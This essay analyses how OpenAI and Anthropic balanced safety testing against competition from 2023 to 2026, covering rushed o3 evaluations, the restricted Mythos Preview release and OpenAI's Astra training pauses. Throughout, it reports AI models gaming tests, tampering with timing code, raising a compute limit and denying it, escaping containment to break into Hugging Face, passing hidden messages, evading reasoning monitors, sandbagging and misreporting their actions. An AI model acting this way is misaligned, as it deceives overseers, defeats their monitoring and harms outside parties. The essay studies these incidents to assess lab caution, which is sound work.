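In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The next model due was o3, and some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

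Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes an o3 tester who said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology "was less important", and who called the new pace "reckless".

The Financial Times compared these few days with the six months OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. But the published figures cover different kinds of work. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from METR, and the 15-day figure comes from OpenAI's o3 system card.

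| Model | Release | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 months | All safety research, testing and retraining |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1 week | METR's access before release |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Access for some staff and outside testers |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days | METR's work |

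OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4, but much of that time went to retraining the model, so the drop from months to days exaggerates how much testing OpenAI cut. Testing time probably still shrank a lot, since people who had seen the process from inside said so and OpenAI defended the faster pace rather than denying it.

A former technical employee also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions saved before training has finished, and then released a different model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. METR tested earlier versions of o3, but OpenAI reported that outside assessors also received the final launch candidates and that it ran a last round of automated tests on them. The Alignment Research Center had no access to the final GPT-4 in 2023, when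 OpenAI was much further ahead, so competition did not create the practice, though it may have made it more common.

The sources' other complaint concerned a more expensive kind of test, in which researchers train a model further on specialized data, such as biology, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI had said it would do this but had reportedly done so only with older, weaker models. For o3, it made "helpful-only" versions, trained not to refuse requests. Testing these versions shows what the model already knows, but not what it could learn from extra training on dangerous material. OpenAI said that no standard required the extra training and that its system cards explained what it had done.

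### Faster tests or fewer tests

OpenAI said it could test faster because it had automated much of the work. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Some of the o3 tests make this plausible. OpenAI gave the model more than 100 hacking challenges and ran each one 16 times, for a total of more than 1,600 attempts. Computers can run many of these at once and check the answers automatically. In another test, OpenAI compared the models with 19 scientists who had answered the same questions about laboratory work. It can reuse the scientists' answers for every new model.

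Automation helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for. They have to notice odd behavior, guess what it means and design a new test, and each step depends on the last. That may be why testers reportedly needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent software, which lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI likewise called its results a lower bound, because a better prompt or more training can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

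Rushed tests of a model's abilities therefore tend to make it look weaker, and so safer, than it is. Even a small error of this kind matters when a model is close to a danger threshold, as o3 was. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would count as High under its framework. The Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 had not reached the threshold. The group may have been right, but a few more weeks of testing could have changed the result.

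The outside testers still found serious faults in the time they had. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1 percent of its attempts. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the code that measured the time in 5 of 24 runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a budget of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later denied doing so.

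An outsider who knows only how many days a safety test lasted can't tell whether it was efficient or careless. It would help to know how many hours of staff and computer time it used, which version of the model was tested, and whether testers were still finding new abilities when they stopped. If scores were still rising on the last day, the test was too short, however much of it was automated. Another check is whether users or researchers soon find dangerous abilities that the developer missed, though by then the model is public.

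METR had better access when it tested GPT-5 in summer 2025. It could use an AI system to search the model's reasoning for signs that it was cheating or hiding its abilities. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward" and says the answers increased METR's confidence in its results. But The Decoder reported that METR had said after testing o3 that measuring a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

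### A late warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, two months before o3 came out, Anthropic also had to choose between keeping a launch date and running a test. Senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then only days from release, might help people make biological weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) notes that competitors were rushing out their own models and that Anthropic was closing an investment round at a valuation above $60 billion.

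Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the company's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video. The testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release date. Amodei says he told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." He asked for more rigorous tests.

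Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then in its older form, required stronger safeguards if testing showed that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. Until those safeguards were in place, Anthropic might have to weaken the model, block some answers or not release it at all. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

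Anthropic's extra testing took about as long as OpenAI's whole week with GPT-4o, but Anthropic delayed its release to finish the test, while OpenAI shortened its testing to meet a planned date and kept an older version in reserve. Anthropic's choice seems more cautious, though the delay was only a few days. By the same account, Anthropic had come within days of launch without settling whether its model could help make a biological weapon. The main source for this account is Amodei, who had an interest in how it sounded.

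Anthropic was not clearly ahead at the time. Bloomberg Businessweek described it as sprinting to keep up with its competitors, but it still delayed. It had a written rule, staff willing to raise the alarm and a chief executive who listened, and a company can have all of these without a lead. If a delay of a few days is enough, a company may not need much of a lead to be careful. The argument for preserving a lead is stronger when the necessary work would take months.

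### Testing with rivals close behind

OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 broadly fits the idea that a company tests less when rivals get closer. But automation also saved time, and a company that releases models more often may need to examine each one less if it resembles the last. Even if competition explains the whole change, the record covers a period when OpenAI's lead was shrinking, so we can't infer that OpenAI would return to months of testing if its lead became secure again.

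The Superalignment promise is better evidence about a company with a lead, because OpenAI made it in July 2023, five months before Google announced Gemini Ultra. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. If that person is right, OpenAI was withholding computing power from its most ambitious safety project while the company was still comfortably ahead. That would count against the premise that a leader spends its spare time and resources on caution, but it rests largely on one unnamed person's account of when the shortage began.

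Unnamed sources are a weakness in most of these reports, because readers can't judge what each person saw or whether they had a grudge. But OpenAI's employees had good reasons to stay anonymous. In May 2024, Kahn wrote that departing staff had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said the company had never enforced this and was changing the agreements. The central facts are better supported than the criticism based on them. OpenAI confirmed the week of tests for GPT-4o and published the 15 days for o3, and Leike complained about computing power under his own name.

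### Testing windows in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that by summer 2026 some outside testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage, and could not finish large tests before release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the voluntary system. Because companies choose whether to give access, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may complain less in public, so the problem could be worse than it appears.

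Good tests were also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so the flaws alone could cost $1 million to $2 million for a test that used 20.

METR had better access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than it had had to o3. It received the final version, another without guardrails, and the model's full reasoning. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that the model could complete half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

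| Treatment of cheating | Estimated length of task |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on test scores from OpenAI. More time might have let METR build better tests, but running the same tests for longer would not have made the figures reliable. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

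Anthropic's cooperation with outside testers was also uneven. In 2025, it gave government researchers several versions of its models during development and changed its safeguards in response to their findings. But in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations before the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it. The institute was to get the model later, when testing could still find faults but could no longer prevent a launch with weak safeguards.

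Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm before its release. The week before Axios published his remark, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. A longer wait before release would not have prevented the break-in, because the danger came from running the model at all.

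## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release in April 2026

Most of the hurried safety tests of 2024 to 2026 took place while rivals were close behind. In April 2026, Anthropic had a clear lead in one dangerous ability, hacking, and chose not to release its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organizations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

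| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing, the program for selected organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use |
| June 12 | The US government restricts Fable 5 and its less guarded twin, Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
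| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

### What the model could do

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both skills for Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

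The jump in writing exploits was larger. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

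Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect their models to develop the same skill just by building better coding models.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

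### How far ahead Anthropic was

The best public estimate of the lead comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026), which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

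Being seven months ahead of the trend means that, at the earlier pace, the best models would have reached this level in about November. It does not mean being seven months ahead of a rival. Subtracting OpenAI's three months from Anthropic's seven gives a lead of very roughly four months over GPT-5.5, but the two intervals overlap, and OpenAI may have had a stronger unreleased model.

Some skeptics thought there was hardly any lead because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that the results matched because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Glasswing's members received, and because some tests were too easy to separate the best models.

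Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported across 21 large organizations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May, but the organizations were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found just one real vulnerability, of low severity. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

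It is uncertain when a rival caught up. On June 30, Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If OpenAI's Astra models had the Critical hacking ability that the company suspected on August 7, OpenAI had probably matched Mythos Preview within four months of Mythos Preview's announcement, but had not released such a model. Downloadable models took longer. Epoch AI's October estimate of their lag in cybersecurity implies that they would have come near Mythos Preview's level in October or November.

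### Repairing software first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also opened the model to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it was acting quickly because similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

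This plan depended on having a lead. If a rival had released an equally capable model without safeguards in April, attackers would have had it at the same time as the people repairing the software. The months of lead time helped the public only to the extent that organizations used them to fix flaws.

Finding the flaws proved easier than fixing them. In its May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the most important commercial software became.

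There are better figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May 22, it had reported about 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November 2, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws of all severities, according to its public count (Anthropic, 2026). It had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about one in eight. The later count includes flaws found by other Claude models.

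These figures probably understate the repairs somewhat, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, raises doubts about Anthropic's records. About five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, while its detailed list of flaws showed only 202. Claude had also rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, and maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 percent. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

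A longer restriction would therefore have helped less than one might expect unless maintainers also got more help. Early confidentiality terms may also have slowed the work. According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, Anthropic later changed the terms to let partners share findings with other companies and the public. Anthropic said the partners had asked for the confidentiality.

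### Safeguards for a public model

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but that it wanted to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. On May 22, it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model through distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, though it expected them to affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's lead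 as well as the public.

Anthropic wrote that it had chosen such broad safeguards to release the model "both safely and quickly". This meant accepting some annoyed customers in exchange for an earlier launch. The short interval after its May warning is less alarming because blocking nearly everything related to hacking is easier than telling attackers from defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had also moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

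Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn rewards by breaking the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window". With more time, the institute might have found one before the public release.

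Anthropic waited 63 days from announcing Mythos Preview to launching Fable 5. If its lead in hacking was about four months, the wait took up roughly half of that lead. But customers would have paid mainly for better coding and research, and Anthropic's lead in those may have been shorter or longer. The restriction on hacking continued after the June launch. Only approved organizations got Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and in October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a program of three levels of access for security professionals.

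### Anthropic kept using the model

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 42 days before the partners' program began. The weaker version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the same day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company first held a 24-hour review, which it had not done for any earlier model, to check that Mythos Preview would not damage the company's internal systems.

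Anthropic describes only one delay to its own use of the model, the 24-hour review. That was probably too short to assess the risks that worried the company most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behavior appeared only later, while staff were using the model. Even so, Anthropic went on to use the model "quite broadly", often with less human supervision than it gave earlier models, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

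Anthropic did not think the model was transforming its research. It surveyed 18 employees, and one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others thought it had an even chance of doing so with three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

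Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that its research slowed. By June 9, it had released two newer Opus models and finished Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. Moving staff to safeguards probably took some time away from research, but Anthropic did not say how many people moved or what they had worked on before. In the worked example's terms, *f* was probably close to 1, so Anthropic gave up a large part of its release lead in hacking and little or none of its research lead.

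### Restraint and compulsion

Anthropic's decision to restrict the model in April appears to have been voluntary. The system card says the company's safety policy did not require it. The policy's duty to use a lead for caution did not apply either, because Anthropic had judged the model to be below the level that triggers it. Anthropic was discussing the model's hacking ability with US officials at the time, so they may have pressed it privately to restrict the model, but the government issued no public order to do so.

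The withdrawal in June, by contrast, followed a government order. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off the models for every customer.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. It later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write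 the same code.

Anthropic trained another classifier, which it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. On June 30, the Commerce Department withdrew its license requirement (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Bove described the result as a fragile truce (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The public got slightly stronger safeguards, but Anthropic complied under protest, so the 18 days are evidence of the government's caution rather than Anthropic's.

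The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it may have disrupted the company's research more than the two months of voluntary restriction did. Anthropic did not report the extent of the disruption.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request. It had more choice than Anthropic, which had received an order, but it may have felt pressure to comply because the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. This makes later delays harder to interpret. To settle its dispute with the government, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so it may delay future releases partly to stay on good terms with the government.

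### Computing power, publicity and sales

Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos Preview because it did not have enough computers to offer it widely. Molyneux suggested this in *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a post on a personal blog, and also suggested that scarcity would build demand. Anthropic was certainly short of capacity in June. It planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for each use until it had more computers. Fable 5 also cost 60 percent less than Glasswing's members had paid for Mythos Preview after their free credits, so it may have been cheaper to run.

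But the June launch also shows how a company can sell a model when computers are scarce. In April, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay its high price. A shortage may have reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up by restricting the model, but it does not explain why Anthropic limited partners to defensive security work or kept blocking hacking requests after the public launch.

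Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a skeptic who disliked that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Anthropic was already preparing for its possible share sale when it launched Fable 5, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

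A company can attract attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell. Schneier's doubt about finding flaws also fits Epoch AI's evidence fairly well. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave the model's skill at writing exploits as a primary reason for the restriction, and Epoch AI found a large advance in that skill. Anthropic probably gained a lot of publicity from a real danger.

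Glasswing may also have helped Anthropic sell to large companies. Its members included some of the world's biggest software buyers, and they could pay to keep using the model after their free credits ran out. But the terms excluded general coding and office work, which is most of what companies would buy AI for. Anthropic also gave access to Google, which is a direct competitor but maintains a browser and an operating system that billions of people use. A company concerned only with keeping its advantage would have had good reason to leave Google out.

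## OpenAI's Astra models: a training pause and a cancelled release

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of the training that leads to future models, delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models had escaped from closed environments. By pausing training, OpenAI went further than Anthropic, whose researchers kept using Mythos Preview while the company withheld it from the public.

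### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off many of the safeguards that its products use because it wanted to see what the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release and that was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

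The models were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. When agents (copies of a model working through a task on their own) got stuck, they began looking for answers in other companies' systems. They also left messages for one another without permission, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

One team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what was happening. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the hacking tests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own models four days later.

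OpenAI later estimated that its newest monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had used monitors on many training runs but not on these tests. Adding them would have taken some computing power but probably little time, so OpenAI could have taken this precaution even without a lead.

### What stopped and what continued

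OpenAI restricted different kinds of work for different lengths of time:

| Work | Restriction | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research that let the most capable models run code or use internet tools | Paused right after the incident | Gradually, as each job passed a review |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks | By August 18 |
| Largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | On hold | August 28 |
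| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Paused on August 7 | As each job met the rules |
| Smaller training runs | Continued under stricter controls, except for some experiments | Some experiments were still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two-week halt began, according to Shepparton News. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dated it to July, while other reports placed it in August.

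The hold on the largest run probably set OpenAI back more than the two-week pause did. If the run was ready when OpenAI traced the break-in to its models on July 20, the hold lasted 39 days. But OpenAI called the run "planned" on August 18 and said on September 1 that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run had already begun.

OpenAI's research lost fewer than 39 days because other work continued, and the company has not said that it paused any pretraining. If research continued at two-thirds of its normal speed, the formula in the worked example gives a loss of (1 − 2/3) × 39 = 13 days. The true speed is unknown, but OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

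OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it did not say how many. It expanded its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It estimated that the monitors needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitored. If that work took a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would take another 5 percent. This is good evidence of caution because the monitoring continues to use computing power after the pause has ended.

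### The Critical threshold

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It had concluded this the night before. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

A model can reach this level under the Preparedness Framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

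By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system.

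The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. It announced stricter security rules on August 7 and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. This seems consistent with the framework's wording, but if so, a company can avoid a complete halt by writing the new rules quickly.

The rules still had some effect. On August 18, a significant number of Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview for the same reason but had not announced any slowdown in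 development.

### Safeguards at release

On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning about the model. The resulting delay was probably shorter than that, since OpenAI had called Astra "upcoming" on August 7 and might have needed some of this time anyway.

OpenAI improved several safeguards before the launch. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for harmful hacking help. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused a broader range of requests from accounts that seemed risky. OpenAI began monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools, using a system that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without permission.

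OpenAI modeled one test on the Hugging Face incident, giving the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after learning how its models had misbehaved in July, so Astra's perfect result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

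The monitors had also become easier to evade. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI had seen no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. The company released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break the rules.

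OpenAI released Astra in stages. Selected organizations received it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its full hacking ability. This restriction reduced the risk of misuse, but it also suited OpenAI's business. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue.

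### The second halt

On September 20, another research model escaped when a configuration error let it contact an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause such activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

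OpenAI announced another pause on September 25. It covered training, evaluations and tool use for the company's most capable models, so it was broader than the two-week pause in the summer. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one with better alignment, which meant giving up some research as well as time.

OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 without internet access.

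The second halt lasted 6 days counting from the announcement, or 11 counting from the escape. OpenAI found and repaired serious weaknesses in that time, which shows that a short pause can be useful. But the company had restarted its largest training run in August after judging the new safeguards good enough, and a model escaped 23 days later. Either the summer pause was too short or OpenAI did not test its repairs thoroughly enough.

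### GPT-6.1 and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of test. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within its authority and whether it reported its actions accurately. These faults are worse together, because a user may not find out that an agent exceeded its authority if it also misreports what it did.

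The cancellation is stronger evidence of caution than the release delay in August. OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product with a planned launch month, and the news came out the day before DevDay, its developer conference. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models.

But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship model to sell. Companies would also be reluctant to buy an agent that acted without permission and then misreported what it had done, so the decision was partly about product quality. OpenAI also kept some of its work, since it planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while trying to correct the faults.

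GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller version, Sol, followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. On the two concerns that had stopped GPT-6.1, the results were mixed:

- **Acting without permission:** The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks.
- **Honest reporting:** In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

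GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests, according to system card passages that Mowshowitz quoted. Some of its good results may therefore overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

OpenAI evidently did not require a new model to be at least as honest as the last one on every test. That may be reasonable, since failing to mention a missing file is less serious than covering up an unauthorized action. But without a fixed rule, outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.2 would have had to be for OpenAI to cancel it too.

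### Whether OpenAI was ahead

OpenAI probably had no clear overall lead when it paused training. METR judged that OpenAI's best public model that summer, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not far beyond other leading models, and customers were already using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Astra was stronger than Sol, but Anthropic was also preparing newer models.

At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model as the most intelligent in the world. The company reported scores of 98 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99 percent on ARC-AGI-3. These scores don't show how far Astra was ahead of its closest rival.

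The dates in Raschka's comparison imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around September 1, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic was level with OpenAI in late October and ahead in November, after OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1.

OpenAI may have been ahead briefly with Astra, especially in private, but it had no reason to think it could wait for long. In its August account of the Hugging Face incident, it predicted that many other companies' models, including openly available ones, would soon have comparable abilities. OpenAI still paused, which counts against the claim that a company can be cautious only when it has a comfortable lead. However, the pauses were too short to show what OpenAI would have lost during a long one.

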